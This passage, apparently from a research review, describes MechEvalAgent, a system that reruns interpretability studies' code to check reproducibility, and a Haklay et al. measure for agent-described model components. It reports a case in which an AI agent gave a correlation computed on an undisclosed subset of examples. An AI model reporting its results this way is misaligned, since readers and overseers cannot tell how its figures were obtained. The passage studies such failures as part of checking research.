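Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that does not need human answers. It tests whether components an agent describes as doing the same job can replace one another in the model. This avoids rewarding memorised labels, but two components could be interchangeable on the chosen prompts and differ on others.

### Agents that check the code

Agents can also review interpretability research by rerunning its experiments. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system that reads a study's plan and report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether they hold for new data or another model. The researchers applied it to 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by humans. More than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility.

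Human experts found 87 failures in these projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and another 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgements, compared with about 45% for versions that could read only the report or could not run the code. The test was small, three of the researchers served as the experts, and only one of them evaluated each project. MechEvalAgent also ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which made it more likely to report extra failures, including false ones.

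Running the code can reveal selection that is missing from the written report. In one project, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's output and the full model's, while MechEvalAgent repeatedly got 0.72. Bai and colleagues found that the figures differed because the original agent had used only some of the examples. The new figure was higher, so the agent had not exaggerated its result, but readers could not have known that the reported figure depended on a selected subset.

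MechEvalAgent cannot find experiments that researchers deleted or never saved. It can compare a study's plan with its code and detect when the researchers replaced the intended method with one that gave a better result. But for the human projects, Bai and colleagues usually had to reconstruct the plan from the finished paper, which may describe only the method the researchers eventually chose.
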